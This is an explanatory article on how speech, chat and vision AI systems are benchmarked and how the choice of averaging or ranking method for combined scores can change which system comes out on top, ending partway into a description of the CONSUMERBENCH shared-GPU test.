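# Aggregate Benchmark Scores and Per-Application Evaluation Profiles for Speech, Chat and Vision AI

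## What speech, chat and vision evaluations measure

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. It consists of a fixed set of material, such as recordings, customer requests or photographs, and rules for scoring. A metric is a rule that turns a system's behaviour on the test into a number. Different kinds of AI need different metrics.

Suppose a circuit-board manufacturer wants one system to caption its meetings live, another to answer customers in a support chat, and a third to check photographs of finished boards for defects. For the captions, the buyer needs to know how many words are wrong and how far the text lags behind the speaker. For the chatbot, the buyer needs to know whether it solved the customer's problem and how long the customer waited for a reply to appear. Counting wrong words would make little sense here, because a good answer can take many forms. The inspection system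 has to find small flaws and mark where they are, without raising false alarms, at the pace of the production line.

These three uses belong to different application classes, which are groups of AI uses that share a kind of input, a kind of output and similar operating demands. Transcribing an archive of recordings overnight is arguably a different class from live captioning, even if the same software does both, because nobody is waiting for the text. An evaluation profile gives the results for one application class separately, along with the test conditions. An aggregate score is one number computed from the results of several tests.

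### Models and deployed systems

A model is a trained network. The manufacturer would use a deployed system, which includes the model, the serving software that queues requests and feeds them to the model, the hardware, and settings such as the number of requests the system processes at once. Speed depends on all of these.

Quality can also depend on implementation details. Reddi, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *MLPerf Inference Benchmark*, the paper behind an industry test suite, point out that even a well-known name like ResNet-50 (an image-recognition network) can refer to several subtly different models. They also report that one object detector's score for finding objects fell from 23.1% to 22.3% when engineers moved it from the software framework TensorFlow to its mobile version, TensorFlow Lite, which cleaned up overlapping boxes around a single object differently.

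A speed figure should be reported with the hardware used to measure it. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured speeds on one type of Nvidia graphics processor for *Open ASR Leaderboard*, an ongoing comparison of speech recognisers. They consider the relative speeds meaningful but warn that the absolute speeds may not carry over to other machines.

### Speech: wrong words and lag

The usual metric for transcription is the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the system's transcript with a correct one, counts the substituted words $S$, the deleted words $D$ and the inserted words $I$, and divides by the number $N$ of words in the correct transcript:

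$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Take the ten-word sentence "please send the revised budget to the office by Friday". If the caption reads "please send revised budget to the officer by this Friday", the system has dropped "the", turned "office" into "officer" and added "this". That makes three errors in ten words, a WER of 30%. (Insertions add to the errors but not to $N$, so a transcript full of invented words can score above 100%.)

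Word error rate (WER) also depends on which differences count as errors. Before counting errors, Srivastav and colleagues remove punctuation, capitals and fillers such as "um", and standardize spelling and the way numbers are written. The best systems on their leaderboard now reach a WER of about 4.4%, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), compared with 20–30% for the best systems of 2005. The 4.4% figure covers a mixture of speech types. The top system gets about 2% of words wrong on read speech and 5–12% on spontaneous speech, which makes up most of what is said in company meetings.

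The common measure of speed is the real-time factor, the processing time divided by the length of the audio. A system that needs six minutes for an hour of audio has a real-time factor of 0.1. A system with a factor above 1 falls steadily further behind a live speaker. Some tables list the inverse, so a factor of 0.1 appears as 10 and higher is better.

Speed measurements depend on which steps are timed. *Fairness Evaluation of Edge-AI Implementation for Cleft Lip and Palate Speech ASR* (2026), a test of speech recognition on a small Nvidia computer, reports one real-time factor for the model alone and an "end-to-end" one for the whole process from audio to text.

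A system with a low real-time factor can still produce late captions. If a system with a factor of 0.1 collects audio in 20-second blocks before transcribing it, the first word of each block appears about 22 seconds after the speaker said it. Live captioning therefore also needs a latency figure. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) defines this latency as the delay between a spoken word and its final transcript.

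### Chat: solved tasks, preferred answers and waiting time

Testers can judge a support chat by its outcome, since there is no single correct transcript. The widely used benchmark tau-bench gives a chatbot tasks in areas such as airline bookings and retail orders. According to *J-tau* (2026), a second language model plays the customer, and the chatbot must resolve the request through conversation, using software tools and following a company policy. Task success is the share of tasks the chatbot passes.

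According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), to pass a task, the chatbot must leave the database in exactly the correct state, and its messages must contain all the information the task calls for. A program checks the messages by searching for the expected text. A chatbot that promises a refund but never enters it fails, even if the conversation is pleasant. That version of the test has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, so each airline task changes the airline score by two percentage points. *J-tau* reports that some tasks are still unsolvable after revisions, so a score of 100% may not be possible.

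Another approach is to ask people which answer they like better. On the website Arena, a user types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes that users cast before the names appear count towards the rankings. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, then gives each AI model a strength $s$ such that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

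Arena reports more than 82 million votes in total. A model with twice its rival's strength should win two out of three votes between them. The votes measure the preferences of people who visit the site, based on their own requests, and the manufacturer's customers may make quite different requests.

Then there is the waiting. Language models produce text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between a request and the first token. Time per output token (TPOT) is the average delay between later ones. *ECO* (2026), a paper on running language models with less energy, measures both at the user's end of the connection. If a user sends a request at time $a$, the first token arrives at $u$, and the last of $n$ tokens arrives at $d$, then for any answer longer than one token

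$$\mathrm{TTFT} = u - a, \qquad \mathrm{TPOT} = \frac{d - u}{n - 1}$$

If a 101-token answer begins after 0.4 seconds and ends after 4.4 seconds, its time to first token (TTFT) is 0.4 seconds and its time per output token (TPOT) is 40 milliseconds, or 25 tokens a second. That is well above ordinary reading speed, which *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) estimates at about six tokens a second. The paper adds that priorities depend on the application. A programmer needs the whole code suggestion before it is much use, while a voice assistant may work at a lower rate as long as the speech never stalls.

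### Vision: right labels and right places

If the inspection system only has to label each photograph "good" or "defective", classification accuracy, the share of images labeled correctly, is enough. When there are many possible labels, testers often report top-1 accuracy, which counts only the system's first choice.

The manufacturer also wants to know where the defect is. This requires object detection, in which the system draws a box around each thing it finds and names it. Plain accuracy is poorly defined for this task. As *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations* (2026) explains, nobody labels the regions that contain nothing, so there is no clear number of correct "nothing here" decisions to count.

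Detection papers use mean average precision (mAP) instead. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025), a paper on recognising Indian traffic, gives the formulas. Calculating mAP first requires a rule for when a predicted box is in the right place. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 10 by 10 pixels and one is shifted sideways by 2, they share 80 pixels and cover 120 in total, which gives 0.67. The predicted box is correct if the threshold is 0.5 and wrong if it is 0.75.

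The tester then goes through the boxes from the most confident to the least, keeping track of precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real defects found so far). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Say the photographs contain four real scratches and the system draws five boxes, of which the first, second and fourth are correct. Precision is 1 up to the point where the system has found half the scratches. It is 3/4 when the third turns up, and the fourth never does, so the average precision is

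$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0 \approx 0.69$$

The mAP is the mean of this figure over all object types, here the types of defect. Many papers also average over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95.

The two versions of the score can differ widely. The circuit-board defect detector in *Structure-Guided Mixed Masked Pretraining and Spatial Continuity Regularization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores 85.5% at the 0.5 threshold and 52.3% over the ten thresholds on the same dataset. A buyer therefore can't tell which of two detectors is better by comparing one vendor's score at 0.5 with another vendor's score over the ten thresholds.

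### Operational measures common to all three

Throughput is the amount of work a system completes per unit of time, such as conversations per hour, images per second or hours of audio per hour. Latency is the delay on a single request. It varies from one request to the next, and can be summarised by the mean or by tail latency, the delay that only a small share of requests exceeds. The 99th percentile, for example, is the time within which 99% of requests finish.

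The mean and the tail can put two systems in opposite orders. Imagine 100 requests to each of two chatbots:

- Chatbot A answers 98 of them in 0.2 seconds and the other two in 5 seconds. Its mean is 0.296 seconds and its 99th percentile is 5 seconds.
- Chatbot B answers every one in 0.4 seconds, so its mean and its 99th percentile are both 0.4 seconds.

A is faster on average. B is faster at the 99th percentile, by a factor of more than twelve.

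Agrawal and colleagues found a similar effect in practice when they tested speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks the guesses. Correct guesses arrive in bursts, and wrong guesses add delay. Compared with ordinary generation, the median time per output token (TPOT) was lower by a factor of 1.3, but the 99th-percentile TPOT was higher by a factor of 1.16.

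Slow requests also matter more when one job depends on many machines. *The Tail at Scale*, an article on large web services, describes hypothetical servers that usually respond in 10 milliseconds but take a second or more one time in 100. If a user's request needs answers from 100 such servers, the chance that at least one is slow is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

A service-level objective (SLO) is a stated limit that a service must meet, such as 99% of first tokens arriving within one second. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter in Google's handbook on running online services, suggests separate objectives when some users run bulk jobs and others wait for a reply. Engineers sometimes count only the throughput that stays within the SLO, which they call goodput. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) warns that a test program that waits for each answer before sending the next request makes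 an overloaded system's tail latency look better than it is, because the system receives fewer requests as it slows down.

Cost per task and energy per task are easy to calculate once everyone agrees on what counts as a task. If a server costs $4 an hour, draws 700 watts and handles 2,000 support conversations an hour, each conversation costs 0.2 cents and uses 0.35 watt-hours. If the chatbot solves only half of the customers' problems, the cost and energy per solved problem are twice as high.

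### Combining metrics and comparing without combining

Calculating an aggregate score means normalising the individual scores, weighting them and then combining them. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes these steps in detail for comparisons between countries, and they work the same way for AI systems.

Normalisation converts results in different units to a common scale. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* advises first turning every measure so that higher means better, which for error rates and delays means flipping them. A common method, min–max, then gives the worst result in the group 0 and the best 1. If the captioning systems on offer range from 4% to 12% in WER and from 1 to 5 seconds in delay, a system with 6% and 4 seconds gets

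$$\frac{12 - 6}{12 - 4} = 0.75 \quad\text{for errors and}\quad \frac{5 - 4}{5 - 1} = 0.25 \quad\text{for delay.}$$

Weights set how much each result counts. The last step combines the weighted results, usually by averaging them, and the type of average can change the ranking. With an ordinary average, the captioning system scores 0.50 if the weights are equal and 0.60 if errors get 70% of the weight.

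It is also possible to compare systems on two metrics without combining them. One system clearly beats another if it is at least as good on both metrics and better on at least one. The systems that no other beats in this sense form the Pareto set. Srivastav and colleagues list 19 models with both a WER and a speed for short English recordings, as of March 2026. These are four of them, with speed as hours of audio per hour of processing:

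| Model | WER | Speed | In the Pareto set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | 5.42% | 525 | Yes |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 6.05% | 3,390 | Yes |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 7.44% | 146 | No |
| NVIDIA FastConformer CTC Large | 8.96% | 6,400 | Yes |

Whisper drops out because Cohere's model and Parakeet both make fewer errors and run faster. The other 15 models drop out because each makes more errors and runs slower than at least one of the three.

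The choice among the remaining three depends on the job. The speeds were measured while processing up to 64 recordings at once, so they give little idea of the delay in a live meeting. They are more relevant to the overnight archive. At these rates, Cohere's model would take about 19 hours to process 10,000 hours of recordings. FastConformer would take about an hour and a half but make three or four more errors per hundred words.

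## How an average hides differences between systems

Suppose the circuit-board manufacturer wants to run captioning, support chat and defect inspection on one type of server, and must choose between systems A, B and C. For each application class, a tester measures how many requests per second each system can serve within that class's limits, such as a maximum delay, and divides the result by a reference system's figure. If the reference system serves 50 speech requests a second and A serves 200, A's speech score is 4.0. The manufacturer now has nine scores but would like one per system.

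There are three common ways to average scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$\text{arithmetic} = \frac{x_1 + \dots + x_n}{n}, \qquad \text{geometric} = \sqrt[n]{x_1 \cdots x_n}, \qquad \text{harmonic} = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{x_1} + \dots + \frac{1}{x_n}}$$

Say that A scores 4.0 for speech and 1.0 for both chat and vision. Its arithmetic mean is 6/3 = 2.00, its geometric mean is the cube root of 4, or 1.59, and its harmonic mean is 3/(0.25 + 1 + 1) = 1.33. Here are all three systems:

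| System | Speech | Chat | Vision | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.59 | 1.33 |
| B | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.93 | 1.79 | 1.67 |
| C | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 |

A has the highest arithmetic mean, B the highest geometric mean and C the highest harmonic mean. When a system's scores are unequal, its geometric mean is lower than its arithmetic mean, and its harmonic mean is lower still. These differences are largest for A, while C's three means are equal. A buyer who saw only the arithmetic means would not know that A is the slowest of the three at both chat and vision.

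### Changing the reference

The winner can also depend on the reference system. If the tester uses A as the reference instead, every speech score falls to a quarter of what it was. Chat and vision scores stay the same, because A was exactly as fast as the old reference in those classes.

| System | Speech | Chat | Vision | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
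| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.75 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.18 | 1.13 | 1.07 |
| C | 0.425 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.28 | 1.07 | 0.85 |

Changing the reference moves C from last to first and A from first to last under the arithmetic mean, and moves C from first to last under the harmonic mean. Only the geometric mean keeps the same order, because a new reference divides every system's geometric mean by the same number (here 1.59).

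Computer engineers argued in the 1980s about how to average benchmark results. In *How not to lie with statistics*, Fleming and Wallace (1986) recommended the geometric mean for results divided by a reference value, because the arithmetic mean leads to mistaken conclusions. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body that publishes processor tests, also uses the geometric mean. Its 2006 test of integer arithmetic has 12 programs. The reference machine takes 9,770 seconds to run one of them, so a processor that takes 2,000 seconds gets a ratio of about 4.9. The overall score is the geometric mean of the 12 ratios.

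Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". What matters, in Smith's view, is how long a computer takes to finish a given amount of work. Smith's example has three computers and two programs, each with 100 million arithmetic operations:

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
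| Program 1, seconds | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Program 2, seconds | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total seconds | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Arithmetic mean, million operations per second | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Computer 1 has by far the highest arithmetic mean, yet it takes 25 times as long as computer 3 to finish both programs. The geometric means of computers 1 and 2 are equal, although computer 2 finishes in a ninth of the time. Only the harmonic mean agrees with the total times, because it equals the total number of operations divided by the total time. Smith therefore advises testers to add up the times before dividing by a reference, if they divide at all.

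The harmonic mean changed the order of A, B and C because changing the reference system changed the workload behind the scores. The scores in that example were ratios, and the harmonic mean of such ratios describes a workload that takes the reference system the same time in each class. Suppose that time is one hour. With the original reference, A needs 15 minutes for the speech work and an hour each for chat and vision, or 135 minutes in all, while B needs 107.5 minutes and C about 106. With A as the reference, the hour of speech contains four times as much work as before, so B finishes first in 167.5 minutes, ahead of A with 180 and C with about 212.

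Each harmonic ranking is correct for its own workload. The manufacturer can choose between them only if it knows how much captioning, chat and inspection it will do.

### Explicit weights

Designers can also publish how much each test counts. In 1992 Intel introduced the iCOMP index for its processors, because many buyers assumed a chip with a higher clock speed was always faster. The index combined several tests with published weights. One test of 16-bit integer arithmetic counted for 52% of the score, and the 16-bit tests together for 70%. Someone who mainly ran 32-bit software could see from the weights that the index was a poor guide for them.

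An aggregate score depends on its designer's choices even when the weights are published. In the first version of iCOMP, a 166 MHz Pentium scored 60% higher than a 100 MHz Pentium. In the 1996 version, which had a new baseline, the difference between the same two chips was 41%.

### Compensation

With any of the three means, strength in one class can offset weakness in another, which is called compensation. The means differ in how much strength is needed to offset a given weakness.

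If system A could not serve any chat requests within the time limit, its chat score would fall from 1.0 to 0. Raising its speech score from 4.0 to 5.0 would then bring its arithmetic mean back to 2.00, but its geometric mean would be zero whatever its speech score. The geometric mean still allows smaller trades, since doubling one score makes up for halving another.

With the harmonic mean, a gain in one score compensates least for a loss in another here. If A's chat score fell from 1.0 to 0.8, the sum in the denominator would grow by 0.25. Speech contributes only 0.25 to that sum, so even infinitely fast speech recognition would only just make up for the 20% loss in chat.

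*Vote'n'Rank* (2022), a proposal for ranking AI models with voting rules, questions whether results on different tasks are comparable enough for a gain on one to offset a loss on another. For the manufacturer they often won't be, because faster captions don't help a customer waiting for an answer in the support chat.

### Implicit weights

An average with equal weights can still depend mostly on one class. In the original example, speech has the most influence on the arithmetic ranking because its scores differ by up to 2.3, while the chat and vision scores differ by at most 0.7. Making A the reference has the same effect on that ranking as cutting the weight of speech to a quarter.

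The rule for turning results into scores creates implicit weights as well. Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *1GC-7RC*, had AI coding agents build and train small models for seven tasks, including image classification, text classification and forecasting. They scored each result by its improvement over a simple baseline program. If the baseline scores $b$ and the agent's model scores $s$, the improvement is

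$$\frac{s - b}{b} \;\text{ if higher is better}, \qquad \frac{b - s}{b} \;\text{ if lower is better},$$

and the aggregate score is the arithmetic mean over the seven tasks.

An error rate can't fall below zero, so the improvement on a lower-is-better metric can't exceed 1. The benchmark has no speech task, but if it did, cutting word error rate from 10% to zero would score 1. Raising throughput from 100 to 400 images per second would score 3, and the score for throughput has no upper limit. If a designer averaged these two improvements, a system could gain more from speed than it could ever gain from accuracy.

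Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the largest possible relative improvement depends on the baseline. In the benchmark, it is 1.92 for image classification, where the baseline is 34.3% accurate, but only 0.26 for text classification, where the baseline is 79.3% accurate.

The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Opus 4.7, has an aggregate score of 0.302. About 48% of that score comes from image classification and about 1% from forecasting, as calculated from the agent's task results.

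The weights would change if the same results were stated as error rates instead of accuracies. The agent's text classifier cut the error rate from 20.7% to 7.9%, a relative improvement of 0.62, compared with 0.16 when stated as accuracy. For image classification, the improvement would drop from 1.01 to 0.53, so text classification would count for more than image classification.

Some designers choose a type of mean that evens out the benchmarks' weights. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) uses the geometric mean to combine the energy that language models use on seven benchmarks. Benchmarks with long answers would dominate a plain sum. With the geometric mean, each benchmark contributes between 9% and 20%, fairly close to an equal share of one seventh (about 14%).

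### Ten tasks out of 498

A mean that penalises weakness can also give a few tasks enormous weight. SWE-fficiency is a benchmark in which AI coding agents try to make existing software run faster. For each of 498 tasks, it divides the speedup from the agent's changes by the speedup from an expert's changes. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratios $r_i$, with a floor of 0.001:

$$\text{score} = \frac{498}{\sum_{i=1}^{498} \dfrac{1}{\max(r_i,\, 0.001)}}$$

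Each task where the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the denominator. A task where its speedup is twice the expert's adds 0.5, and one where the ratio is at the floor adds 1,000. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and hit the floor on one would score 498/1,497, or 0.33.

In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited eight public submissions. The worst 10 tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the score's denominator, depending on the submission. The top-ranked submission, which used Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.225, and a single task made up 33.6% of its denominator. On its median task, it achieved 98.6% of the expert's speedup, which the overall score does not show.

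The auditors then raised the floor to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2 to the denominator. Six of the eight submissions changed rank, and 8 of the 28 pairs swapped order. The submission using GPT-5 fell from second to fifth.

The auditors also compared SWE-fficiency with GSO, a similar benchmark that counts only the tasks on which an agent at least matches the expert. The rank correlation between the two leaderboards (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.45. It rose to 0.76 when the auditors applied GSO's rule to the SWE-fficiency results, but fell to 0.24 when they applied the harmonic mean to GSO's results. The scoring rule therefore explains only part of the disagreement, and the choice of tasks also matters.

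Chen and colleagues object that readers can't tell whether a low score comes from mediocre results throughout or from a few failures, and they recommend publishing each task's share of the score. They consider a heavy penalty for severe slowdowns reasonable, and they don't claim that 0.5 is the right floor.

### When the type of mean hardly matters

In many benchmarks, the choice of mean makes little difference to the ranking. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how well language models handle long texts, combines three category scores with a harmonic mean. Across 26 models, the arithmetic and geometric means gave almost the same ranking, with a rank correlation of at least 0.995, and no model moved more than three places. In the energy study, rankings from the plain sum and the geometric mean had correlations of 0.985 to 0.995.

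Two rankings can be highly correlated even when some models' positions differ widely. *PRISM-VLM* (2026) ranks 42 compact vision-language models. Its ranking has a correlation of at least 0.94 with rankings based on other types of mean, yet some models' positions differ by up to 10 places between the arithmetic and harmonic rankings. This difference matters to a buyer considering one of those models.

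How much the type of mean matters depends largely on the spread of a system's scores. For scores of 1 and 2, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are 1.50, 1.41 and 1.33. For scores of 1 and 1,000, they are about 500, 32 and 2. The type of mean also matters less when the same systems do well on everything. It is likely to matter more when a benchmark combines very different applications, or when systems can fail almost completely on some tasks, as in SWE-fficiency.

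### Adding up ranks instead of scores

Another way to avoid mixing scales is to rank the systems on each task and combine the ranks. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) proposed this for language benchmarks. Its ideal is the Kemeny consensus, the overall order with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the task rankings. Finding that order can take far too long when there are many systems, so the paper approximates it with the Borda count, which adds up each system's ranks.

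In the A, B and C example, A ranks first for speech and third for both chat and vision, for a total of 7. B ranks second in all three, for a total of 6. C ranks third for speech and first for both chat and vision, so it wins with a total of 5. Changing the reference doesn't change the order within any class, so the totals stay the same.

Adding up systems' scores across tasks can rank them in the opposite order from adding up their ranks on each task. Colombo and colleagues show this with an invented example of three systems and six tasks. The order reverses mainly because one task has scores between 10 and 15, while four of the others have scores below 3. The task with large scores dominates the sum of scores but counts no more than any other task in the sum of ranks.

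On real benchmarks the differences were smaller. Colombo and colleagues compared rankings by mean score and by Borda count on GLUE, SuperGLUE and XTREME, three collections of language tasks. Both methods put the same system first on each, but on XTREME the system that was third by mean score was sixth by Borda count. The Borda rankings changed less than the mean-score rankings when the researchers removed some of the tasks.

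Benchmark designers still use this approach. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026) compares vision models on tasks whose metrics have different units and ranges. It ranks the models on each metric, averages the ranks within each task, then averages across tasks.

Ranks ignore the size of a difference between scores. If A's speech score rose from 4.0 to 40, its rank total would still be 7. A lead of 0.1% counts as much as a tenfold lead, so measurement noise can matter more than it would in an average of scores.

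### What Arrow's theorem implies for benchmarks

Ranks have another weakness, which economists know from the study of voting. In 1950, Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate the theorem for benchmarks, with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. For three or more tasks and three or more models, no rule that uses only the task rankings can meet all of these conditions:

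- No single task always decides the overall order.
- If one model beats another on every task, it ranks higher overall.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.
- The rule works for every possible combination of task rankings.

Adding up ranks violates the condition about pairs. Suppose two more systems are released, D with scores of 2.5, 0.9 and 0.9 for speech, chat and vision, and E with 2.0, 0.8 and 0.8. Both are slower than A and B in every class, so there is no reason to buy either. But both are faster than C at speech, which pushes C from third to fifth place there. C's total rises from 5 to 7, while B's stays at 6, so B now wins even though the scores of B and C have not changed.

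Does this mean that every aggregate score is unreliable? The theorem doesn't go that far. As Zhang and Hardt point out, it applies only to rules based on rankings, and it gives no indication of how large the problem is in practice. Adding D and E leaves the arithmetic means of A, B and C unchanged as long as the reference stays the same. (Min–max normalisation is different, because its scale depends on the best and worst systems in the group.)

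Zhang and Hardt studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks. For each, they calculated its diversity, meaning how much the order of the models varies from task to task, and used a program to search for irrelevant changes that would disrupt the overall ranking as much as possible. In the benchmarks that combine ranks, the program could add weaker models to a comparison of the top 20% of models. In those that average scores, it could replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the differences between models on that task but should leave their order the same.

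More diverse benchmarks were more easily disrupted, with a correlation of 0.96 for those that average scores and 0.61 for those that combine ranks. In more than half of the benchmarks that combine ranks, adding weaker models could move one of the leading models at least halfway through the leaders' ranking.

The program searched for the worst case, so ordinary leaderboard updates will usually disrupt the ranking less. But the tasks in a benchmark covering speech, chat and vision would probably rank systems quite differently, which would make the overall ranking fragile. If all the tasks ranked systems in the same order, the overall ranking would be perfectly stable, but any one task would give the same result.

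The condition that a rule must work for every possible combination of rankings may be too strict for benchmarks. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, argue that it is, since metrics are often related. They studied majority voting between pairs of models, with metrics as the voters. Adding other models can't change the result for a pair, but the results can go round in a circle. On a set of logic questions, they found this pattern:

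| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length of output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

None of the three models is an overall winner, because GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two.

Gordienko and colleagues searched for such circles and found them in 51 of the benchmark's 57 exam subjects. They were much rarer in a broad sample. Across nearly 200,000 combinations of subjects, models and metrics, majority voting gave a consistent order 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The order was always consistent when all three metrics measured accuracy, and consistent 80.84% of the time when one measured accuracy and two measured efficiency.

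Models are least likely to have a consistent ranking when the metrics measure different things, which is also when a buyer faces a real trade-off. When there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model still beats every other. If none does, they recommend a shortlist from which the user can choose according to the application's needs.

### BenchHub: differences within chat models

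Averages also hide differences within a single application class. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 existing language benchmarks in ten languages, mainly English and Korean. BenchHub is meant to let users see what kinds of questions a benchmark contains and assemble their own test sets.

BenchHub's taxonomy has six dimensions. Task, answer format and tool use describe a whole dataset. The other three apply to individual questions:

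- Subject has six broad categories (science, technology, humanities and social science, art and sports, culture, and social intelligence), with 64 subcategories.
- Skill separates knowledge, reasoning, and questions about values.
- Cultural specificity separates general questions from those tied to a particular place or culture.

The researchers tested 15 open-weight (downloadable) models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Olmo families on 32,954 English and 21,541 Korean questions. In English, the median difference between a model's best and worst rank was five places across subject categories, three across skill categories and two across categories of cultural specificity. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 31 (29.5%) changed order between the science category and the art and sports category.

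Models with similar overall accuracy could still differ considerably within categories. Among pairs whose overall accuracy was within five percentage points, the median overall gap was 1.24 points. The average gap by category, ignoring which model was ahead, had a median of 4.70 points for subjects, 5.02 for skills and 4.49 for cultural specificity. The overall gap is smaller because leads in opposite directions cancel out. If one model is five points ahead in science and three behind in art, and the two categories are the same size, its average lead is one point but the average gap is four.

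The mix of questions in a benchmark also implicitly weights its average score. Arena, a chatbot comparison site, and MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, both serve as measures of general ability, but humanities and social science make up 25.5% of the questions from Arena and more than half of those in MMLU. In a Korean counterpart of MMLU, 76.1% of the questions cover science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so a lower score in Korean than on MMLU could partly reflect the different mix of subjects.

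To test how much the question mix matters, the researchers ran 100 simulations, drawing test sets of 1,000 questions. They used four methods: random sampling, sampling by subject category, and copying the subject mix of either Arena or MixEval, another general benchmark. On average, a model's accuracy varied by 3.39 points between methods in English and 4.95 points in Korean. The largest shifts were 4.95 points in English and 7.25 in Korean. In just over half of the comparisons between two methods, a model's typical ranks differed by more than chance would explain. The leaderboard's broad order could stay the same even when individual models changed rank.

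The researchers also assembled test sets for five specific uses and compared results on them with results on a general test set balanced by subject. The top five models changed in every case. For an English legal chatbot, they selected questions that required legal knowledge, reasoning and free-form answers. On this set, Qwen3-30B-A3B moved from second place to first, swapping places with the larger Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. Gemma 3 12B entered the top five in fourth place, and Qwen3-32B, third on the general test, dropped out.

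For a museum guide to traditional Korean arts, the top two models stayed the same. Mistral Small 3.2 entered in third place, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which ranked first for the legal chatbot, fell out of the top five. These results come from benchmark questions, so they can't show that the chosen models would serve lawyers or museum visitors better in practice.

BenchHub covers only text, so the manufacturer can't use it to evaluate captions or defect inspection. A language model labels the questions, and on validation sets its labels were correct for 87.1% of subjects, 96.7% of skills and 98.6% of cultural-specificity judgements. Random labelling errors would tend to make differences between categories look smaller, but systematic errors could create false differences. The collection also leaves out some important English datasets, and some models may have been trained on the questions.

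The BenchHub paper still considers aggregate scores vital for tracking overall progress. It recommends reporting the mix of questions along with the score, and testing how much the conclusions depend on that mix.

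## A chatbot, an image generator and live captions on one computer

A system's speed also depends on what else is running on the same computer. A data centre can give each application its own graphics processor (GPU), but applications on a laptop or office computer usually share one. *CONSUMERBENCH* (Gu, Kadekodi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test program for this situation, which runs several generative applications, first separately and then together, and checks whether each one responds quickly enough.

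### Four applications and their time limits

| Application | Model | Test data | SLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Llama 3.2 3B | Real conversations with chatbots | TTFT of 1 second, TPOT of 0.25 seconds |
| Image generator | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo | Short descriptions of photographs | 1 second per denoising step |
| Live captions | Whisper Large v3 Turbo | Recordings of company earnings calls | 2 seconds per audio segment |
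| Background research | Llama 3.2 3B | Questions that need facts from several documents | None |

The main test computer had an Nvidia RTX 6000 GPU with 24 GB of memory, a 24-core Intel CPU and 32 GB of main memory.

The chatbot's limits are based on human reading speed. Its TPOT limit of 0.25 seconds works out to four tokens a second. Agrawal and colleagues put ordinary reading speed at about six tokens a second, so some readers would have to wait for a chatbot that only just meets the limit.

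The image generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture remains. Gu and colleagues set a limit of one second per step, based on research on running such models on small devices. The paper's later results imply about 28 steps per picture, so the generator could meet this limit and still keep the user waiting about 28 seconds for the whole picture.

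The caption limit is two seconds because the application sends the model a new two-second segment of audio every two seconds. A model that takes longer than that to process a segment falls behind the speaker.

The research application is an AI agent that gathers facts over many steps. It has no limit because it runs in the background.

The benchmark's common measure is SLO attainment, the share of requests that meet their limit.

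### Each application alone

Gu and colleagues first gave each application the whole GPU, then ran it on the CPU only:

| Application | Typical latency on the GPU | Share of the limit used | SLO attainment, GPU | SLO attainment, CPU |
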